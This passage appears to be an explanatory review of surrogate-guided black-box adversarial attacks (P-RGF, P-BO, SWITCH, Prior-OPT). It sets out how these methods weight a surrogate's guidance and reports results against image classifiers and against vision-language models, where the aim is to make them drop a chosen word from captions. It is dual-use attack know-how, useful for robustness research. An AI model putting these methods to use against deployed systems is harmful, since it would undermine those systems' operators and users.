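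In the full search, a weight of 1 lowered the success rate by 19 to 34 percentage points. The drop was largest on ViT-B/16, the only transformer among the targets. Cheng, Miao and colleagues attribute the drops to low similarity between ImageNet models, which would make ‖f − f′‖ larger than ‖f‖.

The medians again make the guided attack look better than it was. On MobileNet-v2, half of the successful attacks at weight 1 took at most 26 queries, including the ten used for the random images that start every attack. But the guided attack still failed on 21% of the images after 1,000 queries, compared with 2% without a surrogate.

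Another experiment suggests that the quick successes came from images on which the surrogate alone is an excellent guide. It chose each query using only the surrogate's loss and ignored the target's responses, which amounts to repeating a transfer attack until it works. In the coarse search, this fooled Inception-v3 on 39.8% of images, with a median of two queries among successes. On many of the other images, P-BO at weight 1 probably keeps choosing candidates that score well on the surrogate but not on the target. Each query that scores worse than predicted corrects the predictions mainly for similar candidates, and the search space is large enough to contain many more misleading ones.

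This explanation would also account for the smaller losses in the coarse search, which has fewer directions in which the surrogate can mislead the attack. The coarse search may also help by excluding fine patterns that affect only the surrogate. The experiments do not distinguish between these two explanations.

Besides ResNet-152, the coarse search included ResNeXt-50, ResNet-50 and the transformer Swin as surrogates. With weight 1, all four did worse than no surrogate on every target. On ViT-B/16, the attack did 10 points worse than the unguided attack with Swin, 19 points worse with ResNet-152 and 28 points worse with ResNet-50, so a more similar architecture may have helped. With a fitted weight, all twelve pairs of surrogate and target did better than the unguided attack, although sometimes by only a fraction of a point.

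The gradient of ResNet-152 remained useful in the same experiments. The gradient-averaging version of P-RGF had a success rate of 72.9% on Inception-v3, compared with 54.5% for the unguided RGF attack, and 52.7% on ViT-B/16, compared with 44.2%. This version of P-RGF is designed to adjust the weight it gives the surrogate, while P-BO at weight 1 is not, so the comparison doesn't show that gradients are safer than loss functions in general.

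### Where full weight does no harm

On CIFAR-10, a fixed weight of 1 worked well. With a standard WideResNet as the surrogate, P-BO needed an average of 16 queries against ResNet-50, compared with 83 without a surrogate, and it succeeded on 99.9% of 10,000 images instead of 99.6%. The results on two other standard targets were similar. A fixed weight is therefore not always harmful, and how much harm it does depends on how well the surrogate's loss matches the target's.

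The same paper tested a robust surrogate, trained with TRADES, against these standard CIFAR-10 targets. The more common training mismatch is the reverse, with a standard surrogate and a robust target.

| Target | No surrogate | Robust surrogate, weight 1 | Robust surrogate, fitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.6 (83) | 99.7 (84) | 99.9 (66) |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.7 (93) | 99.7 (73) | 99.8 (59) |
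| SENet-18 | 99.7 (81) | 99.0 (66) | 99.9 (62) |

The figures in brackets are mean queries. At weight 1, the robust surrogate made no difference on ResNet-50 and saved queries on DenseNet-121. On SENet-18 it saved queries but caused about 70 more failures in 10,000 images. Even if each failure counts as 1,000 queries, the mean on SENet-18 is slightly lower with the surrogate, at about 75 queries compared with 84 without it. Standard surrogates did far better, with means of 14 to 25 queries at weight 1. The paper attributes the difference to the dissimilar loss surfaces of standard and robust models.

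So a mismatch in training removed most of the surrogate's benefit without making the attack much worse than the unguided one. This may not hold for robust targets. The unguided attack already fooled these standard targets on nearly every image, usually within 100 queries, so a poor surrogate had little opportunity to make the attack worse.

### A loss despite an adjustable weight

An attack that measures the surrogate's quality should fall back on random queries when the surrogate is poor, but one result suggests that this protection can fail. Cheng, Miao and colleagues attacked three vision-language models, which take an image and a written instruction and answer in text. They asked each model for a caption and tried to remove a chosen word describing the main object. An attack succeeded if the new caption contained neither that word nor a close synonym. The surrogate was another vision-language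 model, MiniGPT-4, and all the attacks used the coarse search.

The table gives success rates in per cent on 120 images, with a limit of 1,000 queries.

| Target | RGF, no surrogate | P-RGF | P-BO, no surrogate | P-BO, weight 1 | P-BO, fitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 35.0 | 54.2 | 68.3 | 95.8 | 95.8 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 46.7 | 34.2 | 79.2 | 83.3 | 90.8 |
| VPGTrans | 28.3 | 39.2 | 45.8 | 91.7 | 96.7 |

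On mPLUG-Owl, the surrogate reduced the success rate of the RGF attack from 46.7% (56 images) to 34.2% (41 images). If the two results came from separate sets of images, the difference of 12.5 points would have a standard error of about 6.3 points and a 95% confidence interval from just above 0 to about 25 points. The evidence for a real loss is therefore borderline, and it is weaker still because there were three target models, which made it more likely that at least one would show such a loss by chance.

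Both attacks used the same images, so the right test would count the images that only one of them broke. The paper gives only the totals, 56 for RGF and 41 for P-RGF. If RGF broke every image that P-RGF did, then it also broke 15 that P-RGF didn't, and the loss from using the surrogate is almost certainly real. If instead the two attacks broke entirely different images, 97 in all, the 56 to 41 split could easily be luck.

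If the loss is real, the query counts may help explain it. The median successful attack took 317 queries with RGF and 91 with P-RGF. About 20 of P-RGF's 41 successes therefore came within the first 91 queries, and only about 20 more came in the remaining 900. The surrogate seems to have produced some quick successes and then stopped helping, as it did in the attacks with fixed weights.

Three causes are plausible, though the paper tests none of them:

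- **A poorer match.** P-BO at weight 1 gained 28 points on InstructBLIP and 46 on VPGTrans over the unguided version, but only 4 on mPLUG-Owl. MiniGPT-4 may simply resemble mPLUG-Owl less.
- **Errors in the measured alignment.** P-RGF has to estimate the alignment from a few noisy queries. If the estimate is too high, the attack gives a poor surrogate too much weight.
- **A bad early path.** Each step moves a colour value by a tenth of the perturbation budget. Ten steps in the surrogate's direction can push the value to its limit, and reaching the opposite limit then takes twenty. An attack that lowers its weight late may spend many queries undoing its early steps.

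If the surrogate did cause P-RGF's loss, the way P-RGF used it was at least partly responsible, because a correctly adjusted weight would have limited the damage from a poor match. MiniGPT-4 also provided useful information about mPLUG-Owl, since P-BO with a fitted weight successfully attacked 14 more images than the unguided version.

### Early gains and late losses in label-only attacks

Some attacks that get only a label from the target also do worse with a surrogate. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* compares Prior-OPT, which uses a surrogate, with Sign-OPT, its counterpart without one. The table gives the mean size of the change each attack needed to fool a vision transformer (ViT), with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

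| Queries | Sign-OPT, no surrogate | Prior-OPT |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 51.1 | 42.8 |
| 2,000 | 25.3 | 22.7 |
| 5,000 | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| 8,000 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| 10,000 | 4.6 | 5.2 |

The surrogate helped the attack for the first few thousand queries and then hindered it, so an experiment that stopped at 2,000 queries would have shown a gain. The architecture seems to matter, because replacing ResNet-50 with the transformer ConViT reduced the final change to 3.8, well below the unguided result.

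Part of the late loss may come from the queries used to measure the surrogate. Prior-OPT needs a binary search, with several queries, to find how far the decision boundary lies along the surrogate's direction, and a second search for the combined random direction. The paper suggests that these extra queries outweigh the benefit when alignment is low, and offers this as a reason why Prior-OPT falls behind a guided version with lower query overhead in targeted attacks. The size of the gap on ViT is consistent with this explanation. By interpolation, Sign-OPT needed about 8,600 queries to reach the level that Prior-OPT reached with 10,000, so an overhead of around 16% would be enough to explain the gap.

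Overhead can't explain the results under the ℓ∞ norm. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Prior-OPT still needed a change of 0.123 on ViT after 10,000 queries, while Sign-OPT needed 0.105 after 5,000 and 0.064 after 10,000. Prior-OPT also did worse than Sign-OPT on the other two transformers, GC ViT and Swin. The paper describes its guided attacks as better than Sign-OPT under this norm, but its results for Prior-OPT with this surrogate show the opposite on all three targets.

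The same paper tested a version of the attack that followed only ResNet-50 and used no random directions. In targeted attacks on GC ViT, this version needed a mean change of 53.7 after 1,000 queries and 53.4 after 20,000. Sign-OPT started at 53.0 and reached 13.2. When the surrogate stops being useful, a surrogate-only attack has no other direction to try, so more queries barely help.

### No clean test on robust targets

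The targets in the experiments described above are standard image classifiers or vision-language models. None of the experiments runs the same attack with and without a standard surrogate against an adversarially trained target, which would be the most relevant test for adversarial training.

The 2019 P-RGF experiments include defended targets, but those defences alter or clean the image. The surrogate helped against them. Under the ℓ2 norm, P-RGF with an adjusted weight raised the success rate from 41.5% to 61.4% against JPEG compression and from 19.5% to 60.4% against randomisation. Against the denoiser, the success rate rose only from 50.3% to 51.4%, but the mean number of queries fell from 3,569 to 2,858.

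The P-BO and Prior-OPT papers attack adversarially trained classifiers using surrogates that are also adversarially trained. Cheng, Miao and colleagues explain this choice by citing earlier evidence that a standard model is of little use against such defences. The choice is sensible for building a strong attack, but it leaves open whether a standard surrogate would have failed to help or made the attack worse.

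Two other papers mainly report gains from using a surrogate. Dong, Cheng and colleagues (2022) report in *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks Guided by a Transfer-based Prior* that both biased sampling and gradient averaging, each with an optimised weight, need far fewer queries than competing attacks. Ntais and Avgerinos (2026) report in *PriSM* savings of 30% to 60% over attacks with no surrogate on three image collections. One of their two methods uses the surrogate to choose where the Square attack should change the image. A map of important regions may remain useful even when the surrogate is wrong about whether to make a pixel lighter or darker, because the attack can determine that from the target's scores.

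Djilani and colleagues come closest to a direct test of whether using a surrogate makes an attack worse. Square, which uses only queries, broke a robust ResNet-50 far more often than BASES and TREMBA, which combine queries with standard surrogates. But the attacks also differ in design, which could contribute to the gap.

Wang, Chang and colleagues measured two mean cosines between standard surrogates and a robust target on CIFAR-10. In the absence of a direct test, the formula for P-RGF predicts that if every image had one of these mean cosines, 50 queries with λ = 0.5 would be worth only about 10 or 4 unguided queries, depending on which mean is used. The attack would therefore do much worse with the surrogate than without it.

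## How attacks reduce the weight of a poor guide

An attack can avoid most of the damage from a poor surrogate by checking it against the target's scores and lowering its weight when the two disagree. These checks take few queries. P-RGF with an adjustable weight uses about two extra per step, and a related method uses only one. When α is near zero, however, no weight makes the surrogate useful, so the attack can at best match its performance without a surrogate, less the queries used for the checks.

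### The best weight for P-RGF

Cheng and colleagues derived the λ that maximises the quality function F. The answer has three cases:

- If α² ≤ 1/(D + 2q − 2), then λ = 0.
- If α² ≥ (2q − 1)/(D + 2q − 2), then λ = 1.
- Between these limits, λ = (1 − α²)(α²(D + 2q − 2) − 1) / (2α²Dq − α⁴D(D + 2q − 2) − 1).

For Inception-v3 with q = 50, the limits are alignments of 0.0019 and 0.019. P-RGF ignores a surrogate that is worth less than about one unguided query, and follows it completely once it is worth 99, which is 2q − 1.

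Between the limits, the best weight rises slowly with alignment and then steeply. It is 0.009 at an alignment of 0.005, 0.013 at 0.01, 0.025 at 0.015 and 0.08 at 0.018, then reaches 1 at 0.0192. The compromise value of 0.5 is therefore best only in a tiny range around 0.0191. Below that range it is far too high, which is why it performed so badly in the experiments with fixed weights.

When λ = 1, the attack returns v as its estimate and skips the 50 random queries. Skipping them saves far more queries than the improved estimates do. At an alignment of 0.02, a step takes about three queries, including the one at the current image and those used to measure α. An unguided step takes 51, and its estimate has a lower expected cosine with the true gradient, 0.014.

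### Measuring the alignment

The formula needs α, which the attacker does not know. By definition, α is the slope of the target's loss along v divided by the length of the target's gradient. Estimating the slope takes one query, at x + σv.

The gradient's length is harder to measure, but Cheng and colleagues estimate it from the slopes along ten random directions. A random direction has an expected squared cosine of 1/D with the gradient, so the squared slope along it is, on average, the squared length divided by D. They therefore average the ten squared slopes, multiply by D and take the square root. Suppose the average is 0.0004 on Inception-v3, where D is 268,203. The gradient's length is then about √(268,203 × 0.0004), or 10.4. If the slope along v is 0.1, α is about 0.0097 and the best λ is 0.013.

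Ten directions are enough to estimate the gradient's length with a typical error of about 22%, but far too few to find its direction. The length usually changes slowly during an attack, so Cheng and colleagues measure it only once every ten steps. They therefore use an average of one query per step for the length and one for the slope along v.

The version that draws random directions on a coarse grid must also estimate A², the share of the gradient's squared length that coarse patterns can express. It does this in the same way, using another set of random directions from the grid. Unguided queries are more useful in this version, so the thresholds change. With 7,500 coarse dimensions and an A² of a quarter, the attack follows the surrogate alone only when the surrogate's alignment is at least 0.057, three times the threshold in the full search.

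### Alignment falls as the attack proceeds

In Cheng and colleagues' attacks on Inception-v3, the average weight λ fell as the surrogate's alignment α fell. The attack's combined estimate kept a higher cosine similarity with the true gradient than the surrogate did. Averaged over the attack, that similarity was also higher than with any fixed λ they tried, even though the attack set λ from a measured α rather than the true value.

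A fixed weight fails here even if it suits the average image, because it is too low in the first steps, when the surrogate is most useful, and too high later. The table gives success rates in per cent under the ℓ∞ norm, with the mean number of queries per successful attack in brackets. The last column is for the averaging method.

| Target | No surrogate | P-RGF, adjusted λ | Averaging, adjusted weight |
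|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 94.4 (1,565) | 93.8 (979) | 94.8 (974) |
| VGG-16 | 98.8 (1,064) | 98.5 (635) | 98.5 (560) |
| ResNet-50 | 99.4 (990) | 99.0 (507) | 99.3 (490) |

With λ fixed at 0.5, P-RGF failed on about 90 more images than the unguided attack on Inception-v3. Adjusting λ cuts the difference to six, which could easily be chance. The savings also remain under a fairer count that treats each failure as 10,000 queries. The mean on Inception-v3 then falls from about 2,040 queries without a surrogate to 1,540 with P-RGF and 1,440 with averaging.

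### Averaging the two estimates

The averaging method combines v with an unguided estimate of length 1:

μ · v + (1 − μ) · (unguided estimate)

The best weight is approximately

μ = α / (α + E[β])

where E[β] is the expected cosine between the unguided estimate and the true gradient. Each source therefore gets a weight in proportion to its cosine. The attacker can calculate E[β] in advance, because it depends only on the number of queries and the size of the image. It is about √(q/(D + q − 1)), or 0.0137 for 50 queries on Inception-v3. A surrogate with an alignment of 0.0137 gets a weight of one half, and one with an alignment of 0.005 gets 0.27.

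With the best μ, the squared cosine of the average is nearly the sum of the squared cosines of its two sources. If the surrogate gradient is as accurate as an estimate from 27 unguided queries and the attacker makes 50 more, the average is about as accurate as an estimate from 77. P-RGF matches only 57 unguided queries with the same surrogate and the same 50 queries, because each of its directions must contain some of v to use v at all.

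The averaging method also skips the random queries sooner than P-RGF does. Cheng and colleagues set it to return v alone once μ reaches 1/(1 + √2), about 0.41. This happens at an alignment of 0.0097, where the surrogate is as useful as 25 random queries, half the number the attack would otherwise make. P-RGF switches only when the surrogate is as useful as 99. Switching earlier loses some accuracy, but each step then needs so many fewer queries that the attack can take many more steps.

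This may be why averaging did better against the defences that alter the image. In the full search under the ℓ2 norm, averaging succeeded on more images than P-RGF against JPEG compression (69.4% vs 61.4%), randomisation (72.8% vs 60.4%) and the denoiser (66.6% vs 51.4%). In the coarse search, P-RGF was slightly ahead on all three. Dong and colleagues kept both methods in the later version of the work, each with its own formula for the best weight.

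### Projecting the gradient

P-RGF and averaging both need an estimate of α before they can choose a weight. Cheng, Wu and Zhu's estimator queries once along v and then along random directions, and it needs neither an estimate of α nor a weight.

Adding up perpendicular directions, each multiplied by its measured slope, gives the projection of the gradient onto the space they span. This projection is the part of the gradient that some combination of the directions can express.

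The attack weights each direction by the slope measured along it, so a useless surrogate direction contributes nothing to the gradient estimate. Suppose the true gradient is (3, 4, 12), which has length 13, the surrogate's direction is (1, 0, 0), and a random direction is (0, 1, 0). The slopes are 3 and 4, so the estimate is (3, 4, 0), which has a cosine of 5/13 with the gradient. If the gradient were (0, 4, 12) instead, the slope along the surrogate's direction would be zero and the estimate would be (0, 4, 0).

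Cheng, Wu and Zhu show that no other combination of the measured slopes and directions gives a higher cosine. The expected squared cosine, α² + (q/(D − 1))(1 − α²), is at least q/D, the value for q random directions without a surrogate. A useless surrogate therefore wastes only one query per step. In the paper's experiments, which use 10 to 20 random directions, this query is 5% to 9% of the total.

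The table compares the three methods on Inception-v3, again in unguided queries. Each method makes 50 queries for its estimate, not counting those used to measure α. The exceptions, marked with an asterisk, follow the surrogate alone and make no random queries.

| Alignment α | P-RGF, best λ | Averaging, best μ | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 49 |
| 0.005 | 51 | 57 | 56 |
| 0.01 | 57 | 27* | 76 |
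| 0.015 | 71 | 60* | 109 |
| 0.02 | 107* | 107* | 156 |

Projection gives the best estimates once the surrogate is reasonably good, but it always has to make its random queries. At an alignment of 0.02, P-RGF and averaging provide two thirds of projection's benefit with almost none of its queries.

### What the guarantee covers

Cheng, Wu and Zhu also prove a result about the whole search. If the expected squared cosine is at least a at every step, the gap between the current value and the best possible one after T steps is, on average, at most

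2L′R² / (a(T + 1))

L′ depends on the step size and on how quickly the gradient can change, and R depends on the distance from the starting point to the best one. Doubling *a* therefore halves the number of steps needed for the same guarantee. A surrogate with a constant alignment of 0.05 on Inception-v3 would raise *a* by a factor of about 14.

The proof assumes that the function is convex and smooth, where smooth means that its gradient cannot change faster than a fixed rate. A neural network's loss is not convex in its input, and the paper leaves that case to future work. The proof also does not restrict where the search can go, while an attacker has to stay within the perturbation budget.

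The floor of q/D doesn't depend on convexity, because it describes a single estimate at a single image. But the comparison is between guided and unguided estimates at the same image, and the two attacks soon reach different images. A guided attack can therefore be at least as good as an unguided one at every step and still make less progress overall, if the surrogate's early steps lead to a region where further progress is difficult.

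### Fitting a weight to past queries

P-BO, which uses the surrogate's loss function f′ as its starting prediction, cannot measure one slope and stop, because it needs to know how well the two losses match over the whole region it searches. Cheng, Miao and colleagues multiply f′ by a weight λ and choose λ to minimise ‖f − λf′‖, the factor that controls the regret bound. The best value is

λ = ⟨f, f′⟩ / ‖f′‖²

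The brackets denote an inner product, which measures how much two functions have in common. At this λ, ‖f − λf′‖ is never greater than ‖f‖, so the surrogate cannot loosen the bound. In the earlier example with two linear functions, the best weight equals the alignment, α. For an alignment of 0.04, this weight makes the bound 0.08% tighter than with no surrogate, while a weight of 1 makes it 39% looser.

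The attacker can't calculate this λ, because f is unknown except at the images already queried. Instead, P-BO uses the target's losses y and the surrogate's losses y′ at those images, with the same similarity matrix K as before. It picks the λ that minimises

(y − λy′)ᵀK⁻¹(y − λy′)

P-BO sets the surrogate's weight, λ, by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that makes the observed losses most probable under the Gaussian process. It refits λ and the kernel at every step, using only the queries it has already made. λ can also be negative, which lets P-BO exploit a surrogate whose loss tends to fall when the target's rises.

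Before fitting, P-BO rescales both lists to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. λ would then equal the correlation between the two models' losses if the queried images were all dissimilar, making K the identity matrix. The fitted values can therefore be read roughly as correlations. By the fifth step, λ was about 0.8 for the targets on CIFAR-10 but about 0.4 on ImageNet. It was lower for ViT-B/16 than for the two convolutional targets, which Cheng, Miao and colleagues attribute to the surrogate, ResNet-152, also being convolutional.

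These values explain why a fixed weight of 1 worked on CIFAR-10 and failed on ImageNet. The fitted weight did not fall to zero on ImageNet, so the surrogate could still help there.

The fit is least reliable at the start, when it matters most. P-BO begins with ten random images. Two unrelated lists of ten numbers typically have a correlation of about 0.33, positive or negative, so a useless surrogate could easily receive a weight of 0.3 at first. Cheng, Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate may be coarse with few data. They estimate the norm of f − λf′ from the smoothest function that fits the observations, but the true difference may be much rougher between those observations.

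### Reversing a failed step

SWITCH, introduced in *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, first tries a step along the surrogate's gradient. If that step fails, it considers a step in the opposite direction. It does this without measuring α or a slope.

This takes one or two queries, so even a weak surrogate compares well with random search using the same number of queries. On Inception-v3, two random queries give an expected cosine of 0.0027 with the target's gradient. A surrogate with a cosine of 0.01 or −0.01 gives a step nearly four times as effective.

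But reversing the direction corrects only the sign. SWITCH has no equivalent of a small λ, so it still moves along the surrogate gradient's line when that gradient is nearly perpendicular to the true one. If the loss curves downwards along that line, a full step in either direction can lower the loss. The attack has then used two queries to check the surrogate and needs another source of directions, such as an RGF estimate.

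### Several guides and only labels

Measuring how well a surrogate guides an attack takes more queries when the target returns only a label, because finding each distance to the decision boundary requires a binary search. Sign-OPT avoids most of these searches by checking only whether a small change of direction brings the boundary closer, which takes one query. It adds the change if it does and subtracts it if it doesn't.

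Prior-OPT, from *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, applies the projection idea to this setting. Each step has four parts:

1. For each surrogate, find its own boundary along the current direction and compute its gradient there. This needs no queries to the target.
2. Make the surrogates' directions and the random ones perpendicular to one another.
3. Combine the random directions into a single direction, using one query for each to find its sign.
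4. Use a binary search to measure the slope along each surrogate's direction and along the combined random one, then weight each by its slope.

The second part prevents double counting when two surrogates have nearly the same gradient, because the second surrogate contributes only the component that the first lacks. The fourth part gives each surrogate its own weight, so a poor surrogate need not reduce the influence of a good one.

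Measuring only signs along the random directions loses about 36% of their information. With 200 directions, one of them from a surrogate, the 199 random ones provide as much information as about 127 exact measurements. A useless surrogate lowers the expected squared cosine by only about 0.5%, and its main drawback is the extra queries for binary searches. If each search takes 15 queries, a gradient estimate takes 229 queries with one surrogate and 285 with five, compared with 200 for Sign-OPT.

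The table gives the mean ℓ2 change needed to fool each target after 10,000 queries. The last target is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Its image network is the transformer ViT-L/14. ResNet-50 is the first surrogate in every row. The other four are transformers, except in the first row, where they are convolutional.

| Target | None | 1 surrogate | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
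| ResNet-101 | 4.75 | 2.16 | 1.98 | 1.65 | 1.60 | 1.61 |
| Swin | 9.90 | 9.63 | 4.90 | 3.69 | 2.85 | 2.58 |
| GC ViT | 7.19 | 5.95 | 3.75 | 3.26 | 2.17 | 2.16 |
| CLIP | 35.7 | 18.2 | 10.4 | 8.6 | 6.6 | 5.7 |

The gains come partly from using better surrogates, not just more of them. On GC ViT, the transformer ConViT alone reduces the change to 4.45, which accounts for most of the improvement from adding a second surrogate. On ViT, ResNet-50 alone had made the attack worse, but adding it to ConViT did no harm. The change was 3.75 with ConViT alone and 3.61 with both.

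The result for CLIP is more surprising, because CLIP's training on image-text pairs is very different from the training of ImageNet classifiers. Using ResNet-50 as the only surrogate raised the success rate from 19.4% to 51.4%, and using all five surrogates raised it to 89.8%. Surrogates can evidently help even when the target was trained by a different method.

For adversarially trained targets, the paper reports the best results on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10 with two surrogates, both of them also adversarially trained.

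### When measuring each guide fails to help

Prior-OPT does much worse in targeted attacks, where the attacker wants a particular wrong label. On ViT after 20,000 queries, Sign-OPT needed a mean change of 8.27, while Prior-OPT needed 11.07 with ResNet-50 as its surrogate and 12.65 with ConViT added. The second surrogate made the attack worse even though Prior-OPT weights each surrogate by its measured slope.

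A targeted attack makes it harder to get a useful direction from the surrogate. The direction that leads to the chosen class in the target may lead to a different class in the surrogate, or to no wrong class at all nearby. Prior-OPT then uses the boundary of whichever other class it finds, so the surrogate's gradient may be for a class the attacker did not choose. The binary searches for such a direction are largely wasted, and using two surrogates adds more of them.

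Prior-Sign-OPT, which uses only the sign for surrogates too, needed 8.05 with ResNet-50 and 7.54 with both. It weights surrogates less precisely than Prior-OPT but uses only one query on each. In targeted attacks generally, Prior-OPT did better below about 5,000 queries and Prior-Sign-OPT did better after that. This fits the fall in alignment during an attack, since measuring a surrogate precisely helps less as the surrogate gets worse.

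The starting point also matters. On ViT, untargeted Prior-Sign-OPT with ResNet-50 ended at 4.85, slightly worse than Sign-OPT's 4.57. When Prior-Sign-OPT started from an adversarial image that PGD had made on ResNet-50, it ended at 4.33. ResNet-50 was therefore of some use against ViT, mostly as a source of starting images.

Other attacks fix in advance which parts to take from the surrogate and which to learn from the target. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* describes two such attacks, CGAttack and DifAttack. CGAttack learns a distribution of adversarial changes, transfers some of the distribution's parameters and updates the rest with queries. DifAttack trains a network to separate an image's adversarial features from its visual ones, then adjusts only the adversarial ones. Cheng, Miao and colleagues object that training such models requires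 an extra dataset, which an attacker may not have.

### Noise, curvature and small gradients

An adjustable weight is only as reliable as the measurements used to set it. P-RGF uses just ten random directions, but the resulting error poses little danger. On Inception-v3, the measured α for a chance-level surrogate would have to be ten times too high before the attack followed the surrogate alone, and an unlucky draw of ten directions practically never produces an error that large.

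Noise in the scores is more likely to make P-RGF underweight the surrogate than overweight it. The slopes along random directions are tiny, so noise inflates their squares and therefore the estimated length of the gradient. P-RGF divides by this length to estimate α, so an inflated length makes the estimate too small. If the noise is much larger than all the slopes, the estimate is near chance level whatever the true α.

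Adversarial training shortens the target's gradient, so noise in the measured slopes can make P-RGF underestimate the surrogate's alignment. Suppose a surrogate has an alignment of 0.05 with a standard target on inputs of Inception-v3's size, and the noise in each slope is about as large as the slope along a typical random direction. The measured alignment α is then about 0.035, and P-RGF rightly follows the surrogate alone. If a robust target has the same alignment but a gradient one tenth as long, the noise is ten times as large as a typical random slope. The measured α drops to about 0.005, and λ, the surrogate's weight, falls from 1 to about 0.01. The attack then nearly ignores the surrogate and relies on random queries, which the noise has made almost useless.

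Curvature can cause the opposite error, making a poor surrogate look useful. A one-sided query along v measures the slope plus half the curvature times σ. Suppose the gradient has length 1, the surrogate is at chance level, and the slope along v increases by 0.7 per unit of distance. With σ at 0.052, the value Cheng and colleagues use for Inception-v3, the measured α is about 0.020, just enough for P-RGF to follow the surrogate alone. Queries along random directions don't reveal the error, because the loss barely curves along most of them. This is one way P-RGF could have put too much weight on the surrogate in its doubtful result on mPLUG-Owl. Querying on both sides of the image would cancel the error but require one more query.

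### The price of a useless guide

The methods differ in how much they spend on checking a surrogate:

| Method | What it measures | Queries per step for checking |
|---|---|---|
| P-RGF and averaging | Alignment α | 2 on average |
| Projection | Slope along v | 1 |
| P-BO | Fit to the losses at all queried images | 0 |
| SWITCH | Whether a step succeeds | 1 or 2 |
| Prior-OPT | Slope along each surrogate and along the combined random direction | One binary search for each |

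According to its formula, P-RGF would probably give a standard surrogate no weight against a robust target. On CIFAR-10 with 50 queries, it sets λ to zero and searches only in random directions when the alignment is below 0.018. Wang, Chang and colleagues measured two mean cosines between standard surrogates and a robust target, 0.005 and 0.012, and both are below this threshold. If the alignment on each image is near these means, P-RGF uses about 53 queries per step, including the one at the current image, while the unguided attack uses 51. With 10,000 queries, the attacker gets about 189 steps instead of 196. Adjusting the weight avoids the loss that λ = 0.5 would have caused, but the attacker still has to find the robust target's gradient with random queries unless a surrogate with a better-aligned gradient is available.

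## Using robust surrogates against robust targets

Transfer attacks on a robust target succeed far more often with a robust surrogate than with a standard one, though they still fail on most images. Djilani and colleagues used a transfer attack called GHOST against Swin-L, one of the most robust ImageNet classifiers on RobustBench. It succeeded on 0.53% of images with a standard surrogate and on 8.16% with a robust surrogate of the same architecture. Against a standard ResNet-50, however, switching to the robust surrogate lowered the success rate from 49.36% to 17.95%.

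### Why robust models resemble one another

The cosines between robust models on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.21 to 0.49, even when one model was a transformer and the other a convolutional network. One possible reason is that adversarial training leaves a network with few features it can safely use, so different architectures use the same ones. Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All*, tested this idea by comparing the networks' representations of images, which are the activations in the last layer before the output.

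A common measure of how similar two networks' representations are is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let R and R′ be tables of the two networks' activations, with one row per image, one column per neuron and the mean of each column subtracted. Then

CKA = ‖R′ᵀR‖² / (‖RᵀR‖ · ‖R′ᵀR′‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 0 if no neuron in one network is correlated with any neuron in the other, and 1 if the two representations differ only by a rotation and a change of scale.

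Jones's article *a better index of similarity* explains how this measure can mislead. Suppose one network detects cats by their ears and another by their tails. Most photographs of cats show both, so the two networks' activations rise and fall together and CKA rates them as similar. Jones and colleagues therefore separated the features with a method called representation inversion:

1. Take two photographs from different classes, such as a toucan and a cat.
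2. Use gradient descent to alter the toucan until the first network gives it nearly the same representation as the cat.
3. Show the altered toucan to the second network and compare the two representations.

If the first network relies on tails to recognize cats, the inverted image is a toucan with a cat's tail, and a network that relies on ears doesn't respond to the tail. Across nine ImageNet architectures, the average CKA was 0.67 on ordinary photographs and much lower on inverted images. The similarity between different architectures rose as the models became more robust.

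Inversion resembles a transfer attack because both follow one network's gradients and then test whether another network reacts. High similarity on inverted images is therefore better evidence of gradient agreement than high similarity on ordinary photographs. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) illustrates this resemblance with examples. Inverting a standard model left the altered photograph looking almost the same as before, as an adversarial example does, while inverting a robust model made visible parts of the other photograph appear, such as the fins of a fish.

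Klabunde and colleagues also checked the earlier result with three more similarity measures and two more datasets, CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Similarity rose with robustness on all three datasets for inverted images, but for ordinary images it rose consistently only on the full ImageNet. The models were robust under the ℓ2 norm, while most of the attacks in this section use the ℓ∞ norm, so applying the result to these attacks assumes that training under the two norms favours similar features.

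The same study found that robust models agreed less often than standard ones on the labels of ordinary images. The disagreement seems to arise in the final layer, which turns the representation into a label. When Klabunde and colleagues replaced that layer in their most robust ImageNet models with a newly trained one, the models agreed more often than standard models do, although they lost some accuracy and robustness. Two models can therefore respond to the same features and still disagree about many labels. An attacker who picks a surrogate by comparing its labels with the target's on ordinary images could easily pick the wrong one.

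The final layer also affects the input gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient is

∇f(x) = Jᵀg

where the matrix J describes how the representation changes with each colour value, and g describes how the loss changes with the representation. Two robust models could have a similar J but a different g, because g depends on the final layer. This may be one reason why the cosines between robust models stop at about 0.5.

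Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, measured the extent to which models share invariances, which are changes to an image that leave a model's representation the same. They trained two sizes of ResNet and two of VGG on CIFAR-10, with and without adversarial training. Robust models shared many invariances even when their architectures differed, while a robust model and a standard one shared fewer.

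Invariances shared by two models restrict both gradients in the same way. If a small change d leaves the representation the same, then Jd = 0, so the gradient has no component along d. Suppose two CIFAR-10 models respond only to the same 100 of the 3,072 input dimensions. If their gradients were otherwise unrelated, the cosine between them would typically be about 0.1 in size, compared with 0.018 for random directions in the full space, but it would be negative as often as positive. The measured cosines between robust models have clearly positive averages, so their gradients must also tend to match in whether they make a given area lighter or darker.

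### Guided queries against robust CIFAR-10 models

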